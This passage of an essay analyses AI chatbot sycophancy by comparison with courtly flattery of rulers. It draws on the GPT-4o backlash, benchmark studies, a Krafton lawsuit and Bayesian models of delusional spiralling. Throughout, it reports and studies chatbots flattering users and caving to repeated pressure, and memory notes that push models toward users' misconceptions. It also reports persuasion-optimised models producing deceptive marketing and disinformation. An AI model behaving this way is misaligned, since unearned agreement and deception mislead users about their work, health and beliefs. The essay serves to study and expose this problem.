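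Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that complaints filled Reddit almost immediately. Some people had lost a tool they depended on for work, while others felt they had lost a companion. One post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes how complaints also quickly filled a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On Sunday, three days after the launch, Altman said that GPT-4o would come back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

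OpenAI also changed GPT-5 within days. In its announcement, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", and reported no rise in sycophancy on internal tests. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI did not explain how praising users' input differs from sycophancy. If the model says "Good question" to everyone, some of that praise will be flattery because some of the questions will be bad.

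The users who protested under the hashtag #Keep4o had several grievances, so their protest does not necessarily show that customers punished OpenAI for trying candour. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the movement, finds that people relied on GPT-4o for work as well as feeling attached to it. Someone angry about a broken workflow does not necessarily want more praise. The study also finds that taking away users' choice of model helped turn private complaints into protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 of the movement's posts by theme. About 15% were about experiences with GPT-4o, and about as many were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it.

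OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who liked its warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That percentage understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because the company had restored it only for paying users, who had to select it. Some of them protested again. Fortune (2026) describes a live podcast with Altman at which the host reported thousands of messages about the model.

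Customers pressed OpenAI for more warmth, as a king might press a minister he finds cold. The company made its model warmer and, by its own tests, kept the reduction in sycophancy. That would be a good outcome if the tests measured everything that matters, but a company under this pressure has a reason to count as warmth what an outsider would call flattery.

### Does competition reward pleasing?

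Experiments disagree about how much sycophancy customers want. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, reports on the version of Cheng and colleagues' study published in *Science*. Participants were 13% more likely to say they would return to a sycophantic model than to a non-sycophantic one, but they rated the two as about equally objective. If users come back more often for flattery and cannot recognise it, a company that trains its model to be candid risks losing them to one that doesn't.

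Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants did not prefer a more flattering chatbot. Participants discussed decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, without knowing which they had. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference could easily be chance. They preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, which suggests that the #Keep4o protesters were not typical users, or that people want something different from a companion than from an investment adviser.

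These results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an ordinary chatbot that already leaned towards the user, and tested whether people wanted it to lean further. Users may like a moderate amount of flattery and find more than that tiresome.

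Companies seem to have settled on a similar amount of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 54 other models from eight companies 60 standard messages, each from a user leaning one way on a decision, then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each first reply. Every model gave more arguments for it than against it. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024, and even if the slight upward trend were real, models would take ten years to become as sycophantic as the researchers' more sycophantic chatbot.

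Competition between AI companies may keep flattery in place without making it escalate the way it did in Tiberius's Senate. Senators used praise to prove their loyalty, and the proof worked only if it went further than everyone else's. A chatbot user has no reason to measure loyalty this way. If one chatbot already praises him as much as he likes, a rival company gains nothing by making its chatbot praise him more.

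Competition can have worse effects when a model's job is to win people over. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to succeed with simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. These models were persuading on behalf of a seller or a social media account, so they resembled a courtier with a plan more than an assistant answering questions. The results would apply more directly to chatbots if companies started training them to sell to users.

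### Tests and second opinions

Independent researchers come closest to doing Colbert's job, because they gain by finding faults and don't need the company's favour. Cheng and colleagues, for example, gave 11 leading models Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Such findings can embarrass a company. OpenAI also advertised GPT-5's lower sycophancy score, which suggests that candour has some commercial value.

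Colbert checked the accounts the king was about to rely on. A published test can show that a model agrees too often, but it doesn't show a user whether the model was wrong to agree with him in a particular conversation.

Tests can also miss flattery that does not look like agreement. In *Advanced AI sycophancy*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suspects that newer models please clever users by raising mild objections that are easy to answer, so that users feel open to criticism without hearing any that hurts. Tacitus records an earlier use of this technique. When the senator Messalla proposed that Romans renew their oath to Tiberius every year, Tiberius asked whether he had put Messalla up to it. Messalla's reply, which Tacitus calls the only kind of flattery left, was that he had spoken of his own accord and would always use his own judgement on public matters, even at the risk of giving offence.

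Goedecke's evidence is thin. He describes a model that suggested reordering an argument in his draft, and a fresh copy of the same model that sometimes suggested changing it back. A model that always recommends some change would do the same without flattering anyone. Still, Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments for and against, so a weak objection would register as candour, and the steady trend they found does not rule out what Goedecke suspects.

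A user can also ask another company's model for a second opinion. That model doesn't benefit from exposing the first, but it could still help if it makes different mistakes. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) works out when a user can do well with several AI providers, none of which shares her aims exactly. Roughly, her interests must be close to some weighted average of the providers' aims. If one provider's model is too cautious about investments and another's is too bold, the right advice lies between them, and competition can help her get it. If every provider errs in the same direction, no weighted average can help. It is therefore a bad sign that all the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's test tended to favour the user's leaning, although the test measured what the models wrote rather than what their makers wanted.

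In the vitamin C example, one model's agreement could raise a user's confidence only from 50% to 53%. Agreement from a second model with the same habits would raise it to 56% if the two made their mistakes independently. If similar training led both to flatter on the same questions, the second opinion would add nothing, though the user would probably feel more confident. Conlon and Schwardmann's averages show that models lean the same way, but not how often they make the same mistake.

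### The chief executive and the chatbot

The Delaware lawsuit *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* shows what can happen when candid advisers are present. In the popular version, told in the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now* (2026), the head of a gaming company asked how to avoid a huge payment: "His lawyers told him no. The chatbot told him yes." Vice Chancellor Will's opinion for the court (2026) gives a more complicated account.

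Krafton, a South Korean company, bought the game studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough, and agreed to leave the studio's leaders in control unless it had cause to dismiss them. By May 2025 the studio was ready to release an early version of Subnautica 2, and Krafton forecast an extra payment of $191.8 million. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

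Kim had brought in Krafton's legal department, but the warning that the court quotes came from Maria Park, the company's head of corporate development. Park had already told him the game was not in such bad shape. On June 2 she wrote that firing the studio's leaders, even with cause, would probably not free Krafton from the obligation to pay and might expose it to a lawsuit. Kim then turned to ChatGPT, which answered that the payment would be "difficult to cancel".

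So the chatbot's answer at that point was candid too. Kim complained to Park about the contract and kept looking for a way out. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if there was no deal, and the chatbot produced a strategy that included seizing control of the studio's publishing rights, winning over fans and preparing material for a legal defence.

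Krafton followed most of the plan over the next month. It locked the studio out of Steam, the online store where it meant to sell the game, and dismissed the three leaders on July 1. Will ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had breached the contract, reinstated one of them as the studio's chief executive and gave the studio more time to earn the payment. The parties settled that summer, and the reinstated executive left again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). The game's developers received larger bonuses (Wilson, *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*).

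It is hard to tell how sycophantic ChatGPT was, partly because Kim deleted some of the relevant conversations. The strategy that Will quotes doesn't praise him or promise that he will win, and it recommends outside advice. It does help him pursue a goal that he had good reason to abandon, but so did people at Krafton. The legal department drafted a letter of demands to the studio's founders. When talks stalled, the head of strategy told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date."

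The case therefore gives little support to the idea that a chatbot's flattery kept a man from hearing the truth. Kim had heard it from Park, and briefly from ChatGPT. Louis XIV learned that his accounts were false because he wanted to know and took them to Colbert every evening. Kim wanted a way out of the contract, and he would probably have ignored another candid adviser too.

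## What changes when flattery is cheap, tireless, personalised and repeatable?

Even a courtier with no rivals had time for only one patron or a few, got tired, and needed years to learn what his patron liked to hear. He also couldn't forget an opinion he had already given and offer a fresh one. These limits are much weaker for AI models, if they exist at all. This makes flattery more common, as Stice noticed. It also changes how much evidence a compliment provides, and lets users detect flattery in a way no king could.

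### Praise for everyone

A courtier had limited time, so he flattered people who could reward him, which is why Plutarch's flatterers ignored the poor. A chatbot answers people whatever their status, and AI assistants now reach more than a billion people, so even a rare harm affects many of them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

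When flattery was scarce, its target could learn something from it even if he believed none of it. A minor nobleman who suddenly attracted admirers could conclude that people expected him to rise. A user learns nothing about their standing from a chatbot's praise, because anyone else would have received it too.

Whether it tells him anything about his work depends on how often the chatbot praises bad work. Suppose half of a writer's drafts are good, and a critic praises 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The value of his praise as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

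P(praise if the draft is good) / P(praise if the draft is bad) = 0.80 / 0.20 = 4

Multiplying the odds that the draft is good by this ratio gives the new odds. The writer starts at even odds, so the discerning critic's praise raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Another critic praises 95% of good drafts and 85% of bad ones. His ratio is about 1.1, so his praise raises the probability from 50% to only 53%. Thirteen critics like him, judging independently, would all have to approve to outweigh one compliment from the discerning critic.

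The generous critic is more informative when he withholds praise. He does this for 15% of bad drafts and 5% of good ones, so a draft he doesn't praise has only a 25% chance of being good. But the writer gets this information for just one draft in ten.

Neither critic harms a writer who knows that critic's habits, but a writer who mistakes the generous critic for the discerning one will be 80% sure of a draft when he should be 53% sure. A prince could notice that a courtier liked everything by watching him admire other people's horses and poems, but a chatbot user mostly sees how the model responds to his own work.

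How often models overpraise depends heavily on the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* compares the praise in a reply with what the user's contribution deserves, based on its quality and the user's expected ability. By this measure, "great work" is excessive for an engineer who does a simple sum but fine for a five-year-old. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, compared with 15.1% overall. Claude praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance".

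What praise someone deserves is partly a matter of taste, and two schoolteachers with decades of experience agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels. But differences in taste can hardly explain a gap between 42% and 1%. The models praised users most freely on the questions where users would find it hardest to check whether they deserved it.

### A flatterer that never tires

If you ask a friend five times in one evening whether you were right to quit your job, he will probably lose patience, which is a useful hint. A chatbot answers the fifth request as promptly as the first, so you can keep asking until you get the answer you want.

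In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested how eight recent models respond to such pressure. Another model played the user in 390 scenarios, sending five messages in each. It repeated requests, cited personal experience or pushed back, depending on the tested model's replies. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position when the user had offered no new evidence.

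In this test, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them. A high share was to be expected, because four of the five replies come after the first and the researchers planned the conversations so that pressure would build. They also wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred versions that a model had already failed, so the rates do not show how often models give way in everyday use. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) also finds more sycophancy in longer conversations about medical questions, where 7.0% of replies were sycophantic, compared with 2.5% in single exchanges.

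The length of a conversation seems to matter less than what the user says in it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) placed a long, unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding before questions designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, the rate of inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 percentage points. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that some models became more agreeable after unrelated material, Llama 4 Scout by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.

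All these conversations are short compared with the ones that worry people most. *SPINE* (2026), a test built for sustained pressure, runs for up to 25 turns. Jain and colleagues mention a man who became convinced he had made a mathematical discovery over 300 hours with ChatGPT.

### Learning what the user likes

A courtier could study one patron for years. A chatbot gets information about its user from the current conversation. Many products also have a memory system, which stores short notes on conversations and adds them to later ones.

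Jain and colleagues asked 38 American students to use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and the students asked about 90 questions each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and measured the share of replies that found no fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised that share by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the conversations themselves raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly in either case.

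Oddly, a summary had more effect than the full record. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than anything in the notes about the student. If so, these models were more like a courtier who has been told to please his patron than one who knows him.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether models agree more because of who the user is or because they have been given any profile at all. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was. But the users were invented characters, and the researchers wrote each question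 to suit its character, so a matching profile may have less effect in real use. The effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

Models can adjust to a user's mood without a profile of the user. In the same experiment, they agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when users signalled in their message that they did not want to hear disagreement, and 14% when users seemed open to it, so people who resist correction also get less of it. Courtiers adjusted to a ruler's mood in a similar way.

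Memory can make a model agree with users more often for reasons that have little to do with pleasing them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user express a misconception to an assistant, then asked a model a question on the same subject. When GPT-5.2 had the whole earlier conversation, it switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one on 5.7% of moral questions. When it had only the notes taken by Mem0, a commercial memory system, it switched on 41.2%. On science questions the increase was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%.

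Bensal and colleagues trace most of this to the note-taking, which tends to preserve the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction, as if a king's secretary recorded everything the king said in council and none of the replies. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on the moral questions. Notes of a correct belief moved models to the right answer on 72–87% of the moral questions they had first got wrong. The models seem to follow the notes whether or not the notes are right, so better notes would remove much of the problem.

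*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored notes that models tend to echo: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. A courtier would have wanted to know the same things about his patron. The more an answer depends on the person asking, the less it depends on the draft or plan being judged. Praise then becomes weaker evidence of quality, as its likelihood ratio moves towards 1. Two users may also get different verdicts on the same plan and never find out.

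### Can flattery mislead a careful reasoner?

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether careful reasoning would protect a user who knew all this. The model is a possible explanation of the delusions that some chatbot users have developed.

In their model, a user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

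1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, choosing or inventing the evidence that best supports the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
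4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the same rule that the writer used for the critics' praise.

The chatbot only supports her latest message, without wanting to convince her of anything. Approval-based training can produce this kind of motiveless flattery.

Evidence from an honest source would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A naive user, who believes the chatbot is always honest, gives every reply this weight. Suppose vaccines are safe but her first message happens to express doubt. A sycophantic reply raises her doubt from 50% to 60%. This makes her more likely to express doubt next, and so to get more support for it. Once she has received twelve more replies for the false belief than against it, she is 99% sure of it.

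Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π, and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. In that last case the replies contain no information about vaccines, so the opinion the user expresses first determines what she ends up believing. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to her opinion, misled her less often than the sycophantic one at every level.

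Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to present. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false belief, so when the chatbot can choose between two pieces, at least one will support it 64% of the time. Erasmus's magistrates, who held back frank advice without necessarily lying, could have misled a prince in the same way.

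The researchers also simulated an informed user, who knows how the chatbot works and estimates π during the conversation. She was misled much less often than an uninformed user, but still significantly more often than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, her risk fell because the chatbot agreed so consistently that she could tell it was sycophantic. A source that is candid half the time can do more damage than one that always agrees, because the user still has reason to trust it. For this user, a chatbot restricted to true evidence was more dangerous than one that could make evidence up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

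The "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title therefore include two kinds of user. The naive user reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her source, and the rate of one in two applies to her. The informed user is much better protected than the title suggests. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts at 50% and has the right assumptions about her source has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood. For the informed user, this limit applies to her average risk across all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible, so her risk can be higher at some of them.

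The United Nations University article *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* exaggerates when it calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed" however sceptical the user is at first. Even a naive user with a completely sycophantic chatbot ends up favouring the truth half the time, though only by luck, and Chandra and colleagues note that starting with more confidence in the truth lowers the risk.

The user in the model also gets evidence only from the chatbot. A real user can ask a doctor, whose evidence does not depend on what the user has just said. The simulations show that flattery can mislead someone who reasons well, but they don't measure how often it misleads people who can also consult doctors, newspapers and friends.

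The mathematics is not specific to AI, and Chandra and colleagues, who mention King Lear, hope to extend it to yes-men. But with evidence this weak, nobody could become 99% sure in fewer than twelve rounds, so a courtier would have had to keep agreeing for a long time. A chatbot can supply twelve rounds in an afternoon and twelve more the next day.

### Asking again

A king who disliked an answer could ask again, but the courtier would remember his first answer and could guess what the king wanted instead. A chatbot user can ask the same question again in the same conversation or a new one. In a new conversation, the chatbot need not take its earlier answer into account.

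Suppose a model praises 80% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. A single compliment has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises a writer's confidence from 50% to 73%. Now suppose he asks up to five times and stops as soon as he gets praise. If the answers are independent, his chances of getting it are:

- for a good draft, 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99%
- for a bad draft, 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%

The ratio falls to about 1.2, so praise now raises his confidence to only 55%. The model has not changed, but the writer has turned a fairly discerning critic into one that praises almost everything.

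The writer's mistake is to stop at the first compliment and ignore the answers before it. If the first answer was critical and the second complimentary, he should be less confident that the draft is good than he was before he asked. A bad draft produces that sequence 21% of the time and a good one only 16%, so his confidence should fall to 43%. He would do better to ask five times, whatever the answers are, and count the compliments. Four out of five would then justify 94% confidence, and two out of five only 14%.

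The calculation assumes that each verdict is independent, which is a strong assumption. If the model always praised the same 30% of bad drafts, asking again would produce the same verdict, so stopping early would do no harm and counting verdicts would not help. Real models probably fall between these two cases. Asking again in the same conversation may be worse than the calculation suggests, because the request signals that the user wanted a different answer, and the models in Pulipaka and colleagues' test often gave way to such signals.

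Repetition can also expose flattery, if the user presents the other side the second time. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of *Social Sycophancy*, used 1,591 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other party's point of view, and 11 models judged the two versions separately. On average, the models told both parties they were not wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

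This test does not depend on whether Reddit users are good moral judges. A model that excuses one party may have different values from theirs, but if it excuses each party in turn, it is siding with whoever asks. For this reason, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls such answers the clearest indication of excessive accommodation. However, a model that ignored the stories and answered "not wrong" at random 69% of the time would also excuse both parties in 48% of cases.

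Some of the double acquittals, however, are better explained by information missing from the rewritten posts. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the rewrites and found that 52% had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the guilty party did, excusing him is a reasonable response. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Real people also leave out embarrassing details, and even a candid adviser will often side with someone who does.

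A chatbot user can describe a quarrel with his brother, then describe it in a fresh conversation as his brother would, and compare the answers. The comparison helps because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, it is hard to tell from a single answer whether a model is affirming the user too much. A king could not have tested a courtier this way, because the courtier would have recognised the story and known whose side to take. The test can fail if the system's memory is on, because notes from the first conversation can reach the second and may reveal which brother is asking.

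## Is an AI user in the same position as a ruler?

Rulers attracted flatterers because they had power, which also affected what people dared to tell them and how many others suffered from their mistakes. Most chatbot users have much less power. Stice replies that in Western societies almost everyone has some power, at home, at work or as a customer, and that ordinary people can now affect others far more than commoners once could. But a customer's power over a shop does not put him in a king's position when he asks for advice.

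### Power over the adviser

The emperor Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, quotes the Roman biographer Suetonius on how Greek cities that held musical contests began sending Nero every prize for the lyre. Nero received their delegates before anyone else. When they begged him to sing after dinner and applauded at length, he announced that only the Greeks were worthy of his efforts, because they really listened.

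The economist Wintrobe uses the story to show that a dictator cannot tell whether his people truly worship him or do so only because he commands it. Neither threats nor huge bribes will get him the answer, and threats make the problem worse. The dictator's dilemma is that the more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure.

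*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In late 1989 he spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had hastily assembled. He had spoken to cheering crowds in the same square before, but this one jeered. His shock is visible on video, and he was dead within four days.

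Their paper turns the dilemma into a mathematical model. If the ruler is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, it still shows support with probability q, which rises with repression. When p is the chance that he is popular before anyone cheers, Bayes' rule gives

P(popular | cheers) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose p is 40%. The cheers then mean very different things in different regimes:

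- if a hostile public cheers 10% of the time, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87%
- if it cheers 50% of the time, to 57%
- if it cheers 90% of the time, to only 43%

The opposition hears the same cheers and can do the same calculation. The ruler can always stop a challenge by mobilising his security forces, and he loses less by doing so the more repressive the regime is. In a mild regime he has no dilemma, because the cheers are believable and discourage the opposition. In a very repressive one he ignores the cheers and mobilises anyway, because he loses little by it. At moderate levels of repression he may gamble that the cheers are sincere, and Gehlbach and colleagues think that Ceauşescu lost this gamble.

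So a more repressive ruler isn't always less secure, as Wintrobe's argument suggests, but in the model he always learns less from applause. A dictator who knows that 90% of hostile crowds would cheer will conclude almost nothing from cheering. Fear makes the cheering uninformative, but he forms false beliefs only if he forgets this.

The same formula applies to a chatbot if q is the chance that it agrees with a user who is wrong. In the vitamin C example q was 88%, so a user learns about as little from the model's agreement as the most feared of these dictators learns from cheering. The user has no power over the model and nobody is afraid of him, but training, like fear, can make agreement worthless.

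The lack of fear matters more for what advisers leave out. Frightened officials may know that the harvest has failed and keep quiet about it. A chatbot usually has no information about its user's life except what he has told it. As Du and colleagues observe, users control the prompts and the direction of the conversation. If a man describes a quarrel with his brother and omits his own worst remark, he has withheld the information himself. He can correct this if he is willing to add the remark, while a king had to persuade frightened people that honesty was safe.

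A user has a little power over future models, because his thumbs-down may become training data, as users' clicks did before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But it is one rating among a great many, and it cannot change the answer he has just read. A king could improve his own court by rewarding frank advisers, whereas a user who rewards frank answers may still get a flattering model if enough other people reward flattery.

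### Other people to ask

Ceauşescu's officials wrote his reports and also assembled the crowd below his balcony, so even what he saw for himself depended on them. A chatbot user who plans to open a restaurant will usually hear from a spouse and a bank too. If he opens it anyway, he will have to pay the bills, whatever the chatbot said. A ruler can put off the consequences of a bad decision for years by making other people bear them.

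The comparison would be closer if people stopped consulting one another. In the largest recent survey of young people, most had friends as well as AI advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on this survey, which Gallup conducted online with more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, but 93% had at least one strong friendship in person.

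Only 7% of respondents lacked a strong in-person friendship. Even if all of them had an AI companion, they would make up only about 21% of the young people who had one, so roughly 79% or more of those with an AI companion also had a strong in-person friendship.

Having an AI companion is different from asking it for advice. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). This is a weak finding because it says only "some", and most people have a relative they would rather not confide in. Ross (2026), in *More kids turning to AI for problem-solving*, mentions the simpler attraction of getting an instant answer at any hour.

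Secrecy may matter more than a shortage of friends. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a national U.S. study in which 19.2% of adolescents used chatbots when they felt sad, nervous or stressed. Most did not tell their parents that they were getting mental health advice this way. Parents who don't know about the advice can't object if it is bad, so a teenager who lives with family can still hear only the chatbot's opinion about their mental health.

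Personal use is less common among adults. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer said they used them for companionship (*Americans and AI*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five said they used them for emotional support (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Estimates also depend heavily on the question asked. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, far below the American 19.2%. Part of the gap may reflect differences between the countries, but a teenager who complains to a chatbot after a bad day might well answer yes to the American question and no to the English one.

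These figures count people who use AI, but most of the figures don't show how many of those people would otherwise have asked a person. The English research suggests that chatbots supplement other help rather than replace it. Gallup's researchers say they cannot determine from their data whether AI companionship adds to human relationships or replaces them. People who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but loneliness may have led them to use it.

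Most users are therefore much less isolated than a ruler, but a minority may not be. In the English research, marginalised and vulnerable young people used chatbots for support markedly more than others did. In Gallup's survey, young people with no friendships of any kind were especially likely to have no trusted adult outside the family. A teenager this lonely has none of a ruler's power, but her isolation is closer to his than a busy executive's would be if the executive had a talkative family.

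### Reasons for suspicion

A courtier's ambition gave rulers a warning sign that chatbot users lack. In a study by Cheng and colleagues (2026), participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as about equally objective. If people discount praise only when they can see a motive for it, they should be more likely to believe praise from a chatbot than praise from a courtier.

Psychologists study flattery as a form of ingratiation, which means trying to make someone like you to get something from them. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier studies. It found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked him. The effect depended on how obvious the ingratiation was and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

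*Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online summary of research on careers, gives more of Gordon's numbers. Across 69 studies, praising the target raised the target's rating of the flatterer by 0.31 standard deviations, and agreeing with the target's opinions raised it by 0.23. An effect of 0.31 means that the average flatterer gets a better rating than about 62% of people who don't flatter. Praise had its largest advantage over the other tactics when the target was a superior.

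According to the same summary, ingratiation still worked on people who saw through it, though less well. Outside the laboratory, its average effect was negative. A reply below the summary points out that the setting no longer predicted the effect once Gordon controlled for how transparent the ingratiation was. Perhaps people at work see through it more often because they know who wants a promotion. If so, a courtier's flattery might also have done worse than the laboratory results suggest.

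People who discount flattery may still be influenced by it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta studied flattery that customers could easily recognise as insincere. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where they worked, customers consciously corrected for the flattery but kept an implicit favourable impression. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* adds that this implicit attitude had more influence on what followed than the conscious one. A suspicious king might therefore dismiss a compliment and still favour the man who gave it.

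Most of this research is about what people think of the flatterer. The old writers worried more about what the ruler would come to think of himself, and an early experiment with computers comes closer to addressing that concern.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave each person sincere praise, insincere praise or generic comments. People in the insincere group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had done. They still reported better moods and better performance than people who got generic comments, and they thought more highly of the computer. Their responses resembled those of people who believed their praise was sincere.

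If praise is equally likely however good or bad your work is, it should not change your opinion of that work. These people had the information they needed to ignore the praise, but it affected them anyway. This suggests that a label warning chatbot users that "this model praises everyone" might not be enough.

But the experiment was small. If the groups were equal, each had about 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a standard deviation between sincere and insincere praise. It also had no condition in which the computer seemed to want something, so it cannot show whether a visible motive would have made people more careful. Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers and from people has the same general effects, but their evidence on flattery from people came from earlier research.

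A more recent experiment found that people do become suspicious of chatbots, but in response to the chatbot's manner. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) assigned 224 people to one of four chatbots, which were either complimentary or neutral and either adapted their stance to the user's or kept their own. Adapting its stance made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral chatbot.

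The most natural explanation is that compliments made the change of position look like flattery, while a neutral tone made it look like open-mindedness. But the chatbot moved towards the user's position in both cases. A user who distrusts compliments may therefore miss agreement delivered in a neutral tone, which does him more harm. Sun warns that designers could exploit this to make people trust chatbots too much.

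Neither computer experiment varied what people thought the machine, or its maker, stood to gain. In studies of people flattering people, flattery worked less well when the motive was obvious. People are therefore probably less guarded with a machine that has no obvious motive, but this is an inference from human flatterers to machines. The difference may also be modest, because people who see a motive are still partly swayed by the flattery.

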